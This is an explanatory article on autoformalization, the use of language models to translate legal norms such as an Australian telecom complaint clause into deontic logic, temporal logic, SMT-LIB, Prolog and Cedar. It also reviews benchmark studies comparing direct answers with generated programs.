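# Translating Natural-Language Norms into Formal Logic with Language Models

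## What it means to turn a written rule into logic

A norm is a rule about what someone must, may or must not do. Statutes, contracts, company policies and the instructions people give to AI agents consist largely of norms, and nearly all of these exist only in ordinary language. People can follow norms written this way, but a program needs a formal language to work out whether two norms conflict or whether a planned action breaks one. In a formal language, each symbol has a single meaning and conclusions follow by mechanical steps. Autoformalization is the use of a machine, now usually a large language model, to translate ordinary language into a formal language. For most of the subject's history, people did this translation.

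Clause 8.2.1(a)(xiv) of the Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, a set of rules that the Australian telecommunications industry drew up for itself, shows most of what the translation involves. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) quote and formalize the clause in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*. It allows a supplier to close a complaint only with "the consent of the Consumer or former Customer" or after complying with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e). Researchers work with the 2012 edition of the Code, but Australian regulation has since changed. The chair of the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) explains in iTnews' *ACMA to set safeguards for telco consumers directly* that complaint handling has already moved from industry codes to enforceable standards, and ACMA (2026) announced in March that a standard would replace the whole Code.

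### Operators, atoms and rules

Logicians write norms with three deontic operators: O for obligation, P for permission and F for prohibition. Two would be enough, because a prohibition on closing a complaint is an obligation not to close it. The operator applies to an atom, the smallest statement in a formal rule that can be true or false. "The supplier closes the complaint" and "the consumer consents" are both atoms. The vocabulary is the fixed list of atoms that the rules may use, together with any variables and types.

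The size of an atom is a choice. Horner and colleagues instruct their language models to split "urgent complaint" into two atoms, one for being a complaint and one for being urgent. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, advised human coders to do the opposite and make "divorced spouse" a single atom. Splitting lets a later rule about complaints in general apply to urgent ones without further work, while combining keeps the rules short. Either way, an atom can stand for a complex definition. Under ACMA's *Telecommunications (Consumer Complaints Handling) Industry Standard 2018*, a complaint is "closed" when it is no longer open in the supplier's system and either a resolution has occurred with nothing left for the supplier to do, or a separate paragraph of the standard applies.

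A rule connects atoms. Its general form is

a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c

where the conditions stand on the left, the conclusion stands on the right, and a comma means "and". There is no "or" in this notation, so alternatives need separate rules. In words, the complaint clause then comes to five rules. The first forbids the supplier to close a complaint. The other four permit it to do so: if the consumer consents, if the supplier has complied with (c), if it has complied with (d), if it has complied with (e).

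The prohibition expresses the meaning of the English word "only". If a translation keeps the four permissions but omits the prohibition, a supplier that closes every complaint on arrival breaks no rule. Horner and colleagues use this omission as their example of an incomplete translation.

### Exceptions, and two senses of "permitted"

When the consumer does consent, the prohibition and the first permission both apply and contradict each other. In classical logic, any conclusion at all would follow from this contradiction. Defeasible deontic logic, the rule language that both Horner's and Cristani's groups use, can handle such conflicts. Most of its rules can be overridden by a stronger rule to the contrary, and a ranking called the superiority relation records which rule prevails over which. To derive a conclusion, the reasoner needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. Every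 rule for the opposite conclusion must either have an unmet condition or be outranked by a rule that supports the original conclusion.

Cristani and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic rule, where ¬ means "not":

AtTrafficLight ⇒ O ¬UTurn

UTurnSign ⇒ P UTurn

One rule prohibits U-turns at traffic lights, and a second permits them where a sign allows it. At a light with such a sign, both rules apply, and the driver may turn because the second rule is ranked above the first. Without the sign, only the prohibition applies.

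The language also has strict rules, which allow no exceptions and suit definitions, and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. Another operator, ⊗, gives an obligation a fallback that becomes due if the obligation is violated. One of Cristani's coders used it to encode homicide in the Italian Criminal Code, with not causing death as the obligation and the basic punishment as the fallback.

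"Permitted" has two meanings that English rarely distinguishes. An action may be permitted because a rule grants permission (strong permission) or merely because no rule forbids it (weak permission). The difference matters when another rule applies to the same action. Suppose a consumer consents to closing a complaint that an ombudsman is still examining, and another norm forbids closing any complaint under such examination. If the consent clause grants an explicit permission, the two rules conflict and someone has to rank them. If consent merely lifts the clause's own ban, there is no conflict and the ombudsman rule applies. The English wording, which allows closing only with consent, fits either reading. Horner and colleagues write the permissions explicitly, which is reasonable but not required by the wording.

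### What the programs take in and return

Three kinds of program are most often used with formal norms. One is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes a set of formulas about numbers, types and truth values and determines whether they can all be true together. It returns "satisfiable", usually with an example that makes them all true, or "unsatisfiable", or sometimes "unknown". It has no built-in deontic operators, so the translator has to state the complaint rule as a condition on compliant behaviour: if the supplier closes a complaint, then one of the four grounds is present. To look for a loophole, an analyst adds a suspicious case to the rules, such as a closed complaint with no consent where the supplier meets every rule on the list. The rules exclude the case if the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and leave it open if it returns "satisfiable", in which case the example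 is the loophole.

A model checker tests whether a formula holds in every possible run, or sequence of events, of a system. It takes a description of the system's possible states and the steps between them, and a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". It either confirms that the formula holds or returns a run that violates it. For a supplier's complaint software, the formula might require that no complaint ever closes before one of the four grounds is in place. A run would violate this formula if, for example, a complaint arrived, the supplier sent an offer, nobody replied, and a timer closed the file after ten days.

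A policy engine does a simpler job while the system is running. It receives a request ("close this complaint"), the rules and the relevant facts, and allows or refuses the request. It relies entirely on the facts it receives, so if someone ticked the consent box by mistake, it allows the closure.

None of these programs has access to the original text's meaning. A solver can prove that a set of formal rules is consistent even if every rule misstates the clause it came from. All the risk of misreading comes from the translation, which is why translation has a long history of its own.

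### From Prolog to language models

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the 1981 Act into the logic behind the programming language Prolog, producing a first version in the summer of 1983. Prolog rules have the form "A if B and C". The first draft of the program closely followed the wording of the Act's first subsection, under which a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there. But subsection (3) deals with people who are not citizens under subsections (1) or (2), so the program had to record when each person acquired citizenship and under which subsection. Much later in the Act, section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, so "is a parent of" also needed a date, and every rule that concerned parents had to change.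 Anyone who translates a law clause by clause should expect similar revisions, because the vocabulary chosen for an early clause can turn out to be wrong once a later clause is translated.

When a phrase was vague, the program gave a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and left the user to judge his character. It generally treated a statement as false if it could not show it to be true, an assumption the research project COHUBICOL comments on in its summary of the paper. This is risky unless the law lists every case. The Act was a favourable choice, as Sergot and colleagues acknowledge, because it consists mostly of definitions, is fairly self-contained, and had no case law at the time. They found less ambiguity than they expected, and said they had not attempted the harder problem of simulating legal reasoning.

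Sergot's group wrote its rules by hand. Thirty years later, Dragoni, Villata and colleagues (2016) tried to extract rules automatically in *Combining NLP Approaches for Rule Extraction from Legal Documents*. They used section 8.2.1(a)–(c) of the Australian Code, which includes the clause on closing complaints. Their program first joined each bullet point to the text above it to make whole sentences. A grammatical parser then split the sentences into phrases, a word list marked "must" as signalling an obligation, and a set of patterns combined the phrases into rules. "Must do A where B" became "if B, then A is obligatory". "Must do A unless B" became "if B, then it is permitted not to do A". For example, a duty to acknowledge a complaint within two working days where the consumer made it by email becomes a rule that applies if the complaint was made by email.

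An analyst had written 36 rules for the same text. The program produced 41, and 24 of them fully matched the analyst's; a second parser raised that to 29. For the atoms, Dragoni and colleagues report that the program recovered 90.78% of the analyst's 65 terms, but that figure counts all 59 terms it extracted, including the wrong ones. Only 49 were correct, which is about 75% of the analyst's terms.

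Horner and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, did not consider the method close to a usable tool despite its result of 29 rules out of 36, because it took many iterations, depended on the layout of the input, and did not save much time overall. Machine learning needed large collections of texts with expert formalizations, and nobody had them. As late as December 2022, Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, still listed translating legal text into a formal representation as an unsolved problem. Language models removed the need for these large collections. Horner and colleagues gave general-purpose models a page of instructions with three worked examples, and judged the results similar to those of the older program.

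### How long it takes by hand

The case for automation is that coding rules by hand is slow and difficult. Horner and colleagues say an experienced coder can code four to five pages a day, a figure they call anecdotal, with a serious risk of burnout. To measure the difficulty, Cristani and colleagues taught 30 people, 23 of them jurists, the basics of defeasible deontic logic in a workshop. Only 14 could then code accurately. Those 14 formalized seven short texts from the Italian penal and private codes, between 673 and 2,344 characters long, and also coded scenarios to which the laws applied. Five technical experts ran the scenarios through a reasoning program to check whether the coded law gave the expected result.

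The average was 3.99 seconds per character, or about two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. The fastest person's rate was equivalent to 54 minutes a page and the slowest person's to just under three hours. The average rate amounts to four pages in a working day, which supports the anecdote, though the sample is small and the two papers share an author. The average also excludes the 16 people who failed at the first stage, so it describes only people with an aptitude for the work. Legal training seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Six of the 14 rated their own legal expertise at 0.3 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and expertise correlated only weakly with speed.

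The coders' error rate was 6%, which is probably optimistic because the same people coded both the laws and the scenarios. Cristani and colleagues expect more errors when different people do the two jobs. Coding the scenarios also required judgments that no statute supplies. In one practice case, Mario buys arsenic and poisons his brother, and the coders wrote a rule that treats those facts as premeditation, which carries a life sentence. A court might well agree, but the rule came from the coders, and the reasoning program would also have accepted a different one.

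Cristani and colleagues estimate that coding the whole Italian Criminal Code, some 436,000 characters, would take 485 hours. Finding test scenarios, coding them and running the tests would bring the total to 2,813 hours, or about 23 months of work for one person. Coding the statute is therefore only about a sixth of the work, and a language model that did it instantly would still leave the rest to do. If the same model also wrote the scenarios, it could repeat a misreading of the law in the tests, and the error could go unnoticed.

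Translation is therefore one step among several. Someone first has to decide whether a norm needs a formal version, since a language model can also apply the English text directly. If it does, the next step is to choose the target formalism, the formal language in which the norm will be written. The choice depends on whether the question concerns a contradiction, a sequence of events or a single request. The norm is then translated and tested to check that the formal rule means what the text means. Only a rule that passes should be used on contracts, regulations or the actions of an AI agent. Someone also has to be accountable when the rule's result differs from that of the English clause, for example when it closes a complaint that the clause would have kept open.

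## How well language models reason about obligations unaided

A language model can answer a question about a written rule directly, or it can translate the rule and the facts into formal logic and have a solver work out the answer. Translation takes longer and adds a step that can go wrong, so it is worth doing only if direct answers are unreliable or if someone needs the formal rule itself.

### Direct answers and generated programs

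*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks for comparing the two approaches. Most of them (5,314) are yes-or-no questions about US state housing law. The others concern federal tax (376), airline baggage fees (300) and immigration appeals (242). A typical tax prompt contains several pages of statute and a few sentences about a taxpayer, and the model has to work out the tax due.

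Each model tried each task in three ways: answering directly, writing a Prolog program with the relevant rules and facts for a Prolog system to run, and writing such a program after seeing worked examples. Dou and colleagues report results for eight general-purpose models, all from 2025, on a "hard set" of 251 tasks. The table gives the scores of two of them, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For amounts of money, the score is the percentage of answers within a dollar of the correct one. For yes-or-no questions, it is macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the "yes" and "no" cases, so a model gains little by always giving the same answer. Guessing scores about 50 if the answers are evenly split.

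| Hard set (tasks) | o3, direct | o3, Prolog | o3, Prolog with examples | Claude, direct | Claude, Prolog | Claude, Prolog with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax, amount (35) | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Tax, yes or no (30) | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Baggage fees (80) | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Immigration (28) | 52.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 7.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
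| Housing (78) | 20.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

Whether Prolog or answering directly works better depends on the task. On baggage fees, Prolog with examples works far better. On yes-or-no tax questions, both models do much better when they answer directly. On housing law, all eight models did better with Prolog, but none reached 47.

The baggage result is probably due more to the examples than to Prolog. The prompts for direct answers included no examples, and o3 did worse with Prolog than without it until it was given examples. Every baggage case also uses the same airline policy, so a checked program for one passenger contains much of what the next program needs. The tax cases share a statute too, but examples lowered o3's score on them from 44.4 to 15.2, perhaps because different sections apply to different taxpayers.

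Claude scored 7.2 on immigration appeals, so far below chance that poor legal reasoning is unlikely to explain it. Dou and colleagues counted any answer the scoring program could not read as the opposite of the correct one, so a model that often answered in the wrong format would get a score like this.

To estimate how imprecise these numbers are, Dou and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of each hard set, picking one of the model's several outputs for each task, and recorded how much the score varied. Claude's score of 70.0 on yes-or-no tax questions has a 95% interval from 53 to 86, and its score of 28.7 with examples has one from 14 to 46. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably real. For o3 on tax amounts, the intervals are 29 to 60 with Prolog and 20 to 49 without. These overlap considerably, so the apparent advantage of Prolog could easily be chance. The intervals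 are wide mainly because the sets are small. In a set of 30 questions, each question accounts for more than three percentage points of accuracy.

The way Dou and colleagues chose the hard set also biases the comparison against translation. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs for every task, and marked a task as potentially hard if at least one of the six programs failed. People then removed the unclear cases. Translation had therefore already failed at least once on every task in the hard set. This selection does not fully explain the advantage of answering directly, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, which played no part in it, also did better on the yes-or-no tax questions when they answered directly than when they translated (68.4 against 52.7 at best, and 66.5 against 37.8). The full benchmark is biased in favour of translation, because o3 wrote the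 reference programs and Dou and colleagues discarded any task for which it failed twice to produce a working program with the right answer.

### Programs that fail and answers that are wrong

A Prolog program may fail to run and so give no answer, which rarely happens when a model answers directly. Dou and colleagues call this an abstention and count it as an error. In practice, an abstention is preferable to a wrong answer because the user knows that something has gone wrong and can pass the case to a person or a stronger model. Direct prompting produced fewer abstentions and more wrong answers. Scoring abstentions and wrong answers alike therefore undervalues translation when someone is available to take over the failed cases.

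This advantage is limited because most errors in every domain were wrong answers, many of them from programs that ran without error messages. Dou and colleagues examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong in Prolog on every attempt. In housing law, well over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. For tax amounts without examples, about half came from wrong facts, such as a wrong filing status. For baggage fees, most were numerical, such as miscalculating the cheapest way to count the bags. Prolog does not correct any of these errors, because the model makes them when it writes the program.

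### Looking up the statute

A long statute in the prompt may add to the difficulty, since most of its provisions are irrelevant to any one case. In *DAR* (Deontic Agentic Reasoning), Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) instead put the statute in a file and let the model search it with ordinary shell commands, reading only the passages it retrieved. They tested this on four of the five DeonticBench hard sets, omitting housing, and allowed ten minutes per task.

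On tax amounts, GPT-5.2 scored 30% when answering directly and 60% with the better of the two main sets of tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36% to 54%. The models could also run Python, so some of the gain may come from more reliable arithmetic. Several open-weight models did worse with tools, including Qwen3.5-35B, which fell from 34% to 11%.

Dou and colleagues' detailed results only partly support their conclusion that weaker models lack the judgment to use the tools well. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest of the three Qwen3.5 models they tested, rose from 53% to 77% on the same tax questions, higher than any proprietary model they report. With these tools, a quarter of runs by open models hit the time limit, compared with under 2% for proprietary ones, so slow servers may account for part of the decline. On baggage fees, however, every open model ended up at 5% or less.

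The two papers also report very different scores for direct answers. On the hard baggage set, GPT-5.1 scored 28% in the DeonticBench paper and 86% in the DAR paper, while GPT-5.2 scored 30% and 2.5%, respectively. Both models ran without extended reasoning in the DAR tests, but that is unlikely to have raised one score and lowered the other. Changes in the setup can evidently matter more than the choice between direct answers and programs, so scores from the two papers are not reliably comparable.

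### Models from late 2026

These models are now about a year old or older, and newer ones do much better on at least one kind of legal text. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on US tax returns written by certified accountants. The models translated the official tax forms and their instructions into a program, with one function for each computed cell on a form. The model wrote one program of over 10,000 lines and used it for every return, whereas in DeonticBench it wrote a new program for every case.

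The table shows the percentage of returns for the 2025 tax year in which every cell was correct. In self-debugging, the model ran its program on sample returns and could revise any part of it. In localized repair, Han and colleagues' own method, it rewrote only the functions whose cells were wrong.

| Model | Direct | Direct with web search | Translation in one pass | With self-debugging | With localized repair |
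| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | not given | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |

The direct scores are low mostly because the calculation is long. GPT-6 got 83% of individual cells right without a program, but some cells depend on a chain of 30 earlier steps, and a mistake in one step makes every step after it wrong. In a program, a function that is written correctly works for every tax return.

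The fair comparison for direct answers is translation in one pass, because the repaired programs in the two columns on the right had the benefit of human-written sample returns with the correct value in each cell. GPT-6 did much better with one-pass translation than with direct answers, but Claude Opus 5.5 did better by answering directly with web search. The percentages fit about 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the translations, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same returns. Tax forms are also an easy case for translation. Han and colleagues chose them because they are already close to software and need less interpretation than a statute.

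*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models on harder problems. Its 240 tasks come from six areas, including tax, public procurement, cybersecurity and game rules. The facts are spread over several files, and the models may search the files and run code. The best of the 11 models, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 55%. The scoring is somewhat stricter than plain accuracy, because a correct answer lost marks if another model judged its reasoning weak. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86% on tax but only about 26% on procurement and on questions about the database PostgreSQL. The average score across all models fell from 76.5 on tasks with three rules or fewer to 23.6 on tasks with 14 or more.

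When GPT-6.1-Sol failed, its first decisive mistake was most often choosing the wrong rules (55% of failures), even though it had found the relevant evidence. Yuan and colleagues gave the model a checked list of the applicable rules and the connections between them, but its score rose only to 60%. The model still had to collect the facts from the files and keep track of how they changed, and a solver would not have done either task for it.

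### Reasoning with "must" and "may"

Benchmarks like these mix reading, arithmetic and logic. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) isolated the logic by asking five models whether a conclusion follows from a premise. Normative items were about what is obligatory or permitted. Most had epistemic counterparts of the same logical form, about what is certain or possible. For example, "it is obligatory, so it is permitted" corresponds to "it is certain, so it is possible". The test had 640 normative and 480 epistemic items with one premise, and another 480 items in each domain with two premises.

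The models did not consistently do worse on normative items than on epistemic ones, which is evidence against a general weakness with obligations. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 84% on the normative single-premise items and 94% on the epistemic ones, but with two premises it scored 78% on the normative items and 63% on the epistemic ones.

GPT-4o was inconsistent in judging two logically equivalent inferences. It accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" in only 57% of cases, but accepted the step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" every time. Ozeki and colleagues trace this partly to wording. In one item, GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health", because a duty leaves no choice. That is a sensible reading of the English, and the benchmark is arguably wrong to mark it as an error. But "can choose to" is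 only one of five phrases that the dataset uses for permission, so it may not explain all the failures. A solver cannot be inconsistent in this way, because both steps are valid if its rules make every obligatory action permitted, and neither is valid otherwise.

Consistency does not guarantee sensible conclusions, however. In another item, the premise is "You must pay your taxes" and the conclusion is "You must pay your taxes or evade them". Ozeki and colleagues count this inference as invalid, in line with most people's intuition, and GPT-4o answered only 40% of such items correctly. But the inference, known as Ross's paradox, is valid in standard deontic logic, so a solver based on that logic would always accept it.

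The content of the sentences also affected the answers, which should have depended only on logical form. On single-premise normative items, GPT-4o scored 94% when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they contradicted it. This matters for real rules because people mostly consult a rule's text when they cannot guess what it requires.

Compliance checking is harder still because it requires finding violations. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a guard must unlock the door if it is sunny. Four cards read "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving", and the model must pick those that could reveal a violation. Three of nine open-weight models correctly picked "sunny" and "guard leaving". Another three picked "sunny" and "guard unlocking the door", the two cards that match the words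 of the rule. This is wrong because a guard who unlocks the door has not broken the rule, whatever the weather. The paper presents this item as an example of an error, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

### Seeing an obligation wherever there is a "must"

A model has to recognize an obligation before it can reason about one. This is difficult in English because "must" and "should" also appear in advice, such as "You should have an umbrella when it rains", which imposes no duty. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether 445 everyday sentences that express no obligation were "deontic", with and without an added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o labeled 2% of the plain sentences and 98% of the modified ones as deontic.

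People also react to these words, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), human raters gave the everyday sentences an average of 1.9 without such a word and 3.3 with one. GPT-4o's ratings went from 0.1 to 4.9.

The 98% overstates the problem, because the question is ambiguous and a linguist might well call any sentence with "must" deontic. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o said yes to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added word, though some other models still reacted to it. The bias also had no consistent effect on 110 scenarios where a person cannot meet an obligation and the model must decide whether it still applies. Four worked examples and a request to explain the reasoning cut the average rate of false obligations across six models from 88% to 28%.

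The opposite error may be more serious for anyone who works with legal texts. Park and colleagues also used sentences that do describe duties, such as a father updating his children's emergency contacts at school. When these sentences had no word like "must", GPT-4o recognized only 6% of them as deontic. Such a model could also miss the duty in a contract that reads "the supplier bears the cost of return". Translation does not remove this problem, because the model still has to recognize the obligation, but it makes the result easier to check by producing a list of rules that a person can read for omissions.

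### When a direct answer is enough

Direct reasoning is enough when the rules are few, complete and clearly worded. In *PrologMCP* (2026), models with extended reasoning correctly answered all 400 questions about short, artificial rule sets, at every depth of reasoning. Models that translated the rules into Prolog did too. For a one-off question of this kind, a formal version adds work with no benefit. Direct answers also make sense where the outcome depends on weighing evidence. On 28 immigration appeals, GPT-5.1 scored 71.5 when answering directly and at most 65.9 with Prolog, although with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

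The case for translation is strongest when the calculation is long and the same rules apply to many cases, as with tax returns. The evidence is not limited to tax, since researchers have made similar comparisons for contracts and questions about policies. Translation also has benefits besides accuracy. A direct answer may come with an explanation, but the explanation covers one case and can change if the question is asked again. A formal rule gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and a lawyer can read it before anyone relies on it. This consistency depends on reusing the rule. A system that writes a new program for every case, as in DeonticBench, produces programs that a person can inspect, but it may interpret the statute differently each time.

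Han and colleagues show that inspecting code can expose its errors. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compare 50 cells from the tax program that Claude Opus 5.5 had written with a reference version. The agent proved that 43 pairs always give the same result and found inputs on which the other seven differ. Six of these differences came from errors in the model's program. The seventh came from an error in the reference code, which gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the official instructions specify $200,000. Any program with that line would repeat the mistake for every such taxpayer whose return depended on it, until someone compared the line with the instructions.

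## Choosing the formal language

A norm can lose part of its meaning in one formal language but not in another. The complaint clause of the Australian Code is a good test, because it combines a ban with exceptions. It lets a supplier close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e). In the versions below, doneC, doneD and doneE stand for compliance with those three clauses.

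### Defeasible deontic logic

```
ban:      complaint ⇒ O ¬close
consent:  complaint, consumerConsents ⇒ P close
c:        complaint, doneC ⇒ P close
d:        complaint, doneD ⇒ P close
e:        complaint, doneE ⇒ P close
consent > ban,  c > ban,  d > ban,  e > ban
```

The first line makes it obligatory not to close a complaint. The next four lines permit closing it, one line for each ground, and the last line ranks every permission above that obligation.

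Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, apply the logic's usual test separately to obligations and explicit permissions. A rule for the conclusion must prevail over every applicable rule against it. If the consumer has consented and no other ground exists, the ban and the consent rule both apply, and the result depends on their ranking.

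| Ranking | Is closing forbidden? | Is closing explicitly permitted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not derived | Not derived |
| Consent rule above ban | Not derived | Derived |
| Ban above consent rule | Derived | Not derived |

With no ranking between the two rules, each blocks the other. Closing a complaint is then only weakly permitted, because neither the prohibition nor the permission takes effect. A program that only blocks forbidden actions would still behave correctly. The missing ranking matters when another norm depends on the permission, such as a rule that a supplier may archive any complaint it is permitted to close.

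Horner and colleagues left rankings out of their study because their text rarely needed them, so their version of this clause gives the result in the top row. They also marked down a translation that listed the absence of each of the four grounds as a condition of the ban, since "complaint" alone would have been enough. Without a ranking, though, the longer rule works better. When the consumer consents, one of its conditions fails, so the ban doesn't apply and the reasoner derives the permission. But unlike the short rule, which covers every complaint, the longer one doesn't apply when a file contains nothing about consent, because the absence of consent has to be a known fact.

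If a supplier closes a complaint without any ground, the reasoner derives both that the supplier closed it and that the supplier was obliged not to. The two are consistent because the obligation concerns what should happen. Together they constitute a violation, to which the operator ⊗ can attach a consequence. Governatori and colleagues show this with section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which is structured like the complaint clause. It bans credit activity and imposes a civil penalty of 2,000 units if the ban is violated, while a higher-ranked rule permits the activity for anyone with a licence.

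This version of the logic has no way to measure time, so Horner's expert formalization puts the deadline in the name of an atom, "resolvable15Days". A separate program has to count the days and determine whether the atom is true.

### Linear temporal logic

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a whole run of a system.

```
G (close → (consent ∨ doneC ∨ doneD ∨ doneE))
```

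G means "always", → means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". In every state of the run, if the supplier closes the complaint, one of the four grounds holds. The clause also fits a formula with W, "weak until":

```
¬close W (consent ∨ doneC ∨ doneD ∨ doneE)
```

Here the supplier does not close the complaint until a ground arises, and never closes it if none does. The two formulas give different results if a consumer consents on Monday and withdraws consent on Tuesday, and the supplier closes the complaint on Wednesday. Closing the complaint then violates the formula with G, provided "consent" is true only while the consent lasts. It does not violate the formula with W, because one moment of consent lifts the ban permanently. The clause does not cover withdrawal, so the translator has to choose which result is right.

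Both formulas keep the exceptions as a list of alternatives but lose the explicit permission, because LTL cannot distinguish an action that a rule permits from one that no rule mentions. A violation is a run on which the formula is false, and specifying what should happen after a violation requires further formulas. LTL is best at expressing order. It has no built-in measure of duration, so "eventually" allows any delay, and a two-day limit requires either counting steps or using a temporal logic with clocks.

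### SMT-LIB

SMT-LIB is the standard input language for SMT solvers.

```
(declare-const close Bool)
(declare-const consent Bool)
(declare-const doneC Bool)
(declare-const doneD Bool)
(declare-const doneE Bool)
(declare-const breach Bool)
(assert (= breach
  (and close (not (or consent doneC doneD doneE)))))
(assert close)
(assert (not consent))
(check-sat)
```

The first six lines declare statements that can be true or false. The long assertion defines a breach as closing a complaint without any of the four grounds. The next two lines describe a complaint closed without consent, and the last line checks whether all the assertions can be true together.

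The variable "breach" represents a violation as an ordinary fact that other rules can use. If the file instead simply asserted that closing requires a ground, an unlawful closure would make the formulas contradictory, and the solver could only return "unsatisfiable".

In this case the solver returns "satisfiable" whether the user adds that there was a breach or that there was none. The file does not record whether the supplier complied with (c), (d) or (e), so the solver can assign either value to each. Two "satisfiable" answers mean that the facts do not settle the case, which is useful to know when records are incomplete.

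SMT-LIB has no operator for permission, so the translator has to write each exception into the definition of a breach. Dates and amounts are easy to express because the language has numbers. For instance, `(<= consentDay closeDay)` requires consent no later than the day of closing.

### Prolog

```
may_close(X) :- complaint(X), consent(X).
may_close(X) :- complaint(X), done_c(X).
may_close(X) :- complaint(X), done_d(X).
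may_close(X) :- complaint(X), done_e(X).
breach(X) :- complaint(X), closed(X), \+ may_close(X).
```

X stands for any complaint, `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first four rules give the grounds for closing a complaint. In the last rule, `\+` means "cannot be shown", so a closed complaint is a breach if the program finds no ground for closing it.

The ban is implicit, because Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false. If somebody forgot to record the consent, Prolog reports a breach, whereas the SMT solver would leave it undecided. The permission appears only as a name, since Prolog attaches no special meaning to "may". The rules are not ranked either, so an ombudsman rule that overrides consent would have to be written as an extra condition in the consent rule. Violations are easy to record, and dates can be added as further arguments.

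Prolog has a long history in law and remains a common target language when language models formalize legal text. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o helped turn US tax provisions into Prolog rules to detect an inconsistency. Without expert guidance, the model struggled to find this inconsistency in the text itself.

### Cedar

Cedar is a policy language from Amazon Web Services for deciding whether to allow a request.

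```
permit (
  principal is Supplier,
  action == Action::"CloseComplaint",
  resource is Complaint
)
when {
  resource.consent || resource.doneC ||
  resource.doneD || resource.doneE
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the thing the request concerns. The policy allows a supplier to close a complaint when at least one of the four grounds is recorded on it (`||` means "or").

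As in Prolog, the ban is unwritten, because Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits. In Cedar, a `forbid` policy always overrides a `permit` policy (the bottom row of the ranking table above), and there is no way to reverse this. A written general ban on closing complaints would therefore block closures even with consent. A translator who wants to write the ban out has to put the four grounds inside it, after the word `unless`.

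The Cedar version keeps the explicit permission but loses much else. Cedar can refuse a closure, but it cannot state what a supplier owes after closing a complaint unlawfully. It also cannot express a duty to act, such as acknowledging a complaint within two working days, because it evaluates a policy only when a request arrives. It keeps no history, so the calling program has to supply any relevant earlier events.

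### Criteria for the choice

Most formal languages can express exceptions, but they differ in how much work it takes to add one later. Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues (2025), in *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms*, give an example from German traffic law. The regulation forbids drivers to cross a solid line. Translated literally into ordinary logic, it forces an autonomous car to wait behind an obstacle that blocks its lane. German courts recognize an exception, not written in the regulation, for passing a stationary obstacle. A coder using defeasible logic can add this exception as a separate rule that ranks above the ban, whereas in ordinary logic the coder has to rewrite the ban for this exception and each later one.

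Deontic languages are better suited to duties that arise after a breach. Governatori and colleagues describe an invoice due within seven days, with 5% interest if the customer misses the deadline and 10% if the customer does not pay the 5% either. If each duty is a separate rule, a customer who eventually pays the 10% has violated two of the three. If the operator ⊗ joins the duties into one rule, the same customer complies, though less well than by paying on time. Other languages can express this too, but only if the translator defines the degrees of compliance.

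SMT-LIB and ordinary programming languages are well suited to norms that involve deadlines and arithmetic. One provision in Han and colleagues' tax program caps the deduction for state and local taxes at $40,000 for most filers and lowers the cap by 30% of income above $500,000, but not below $10,000. Deontic operators would add nothing to this calculation. Even a language with good arithmetic can't interpret "two working days" unless someone supplies a calendar.

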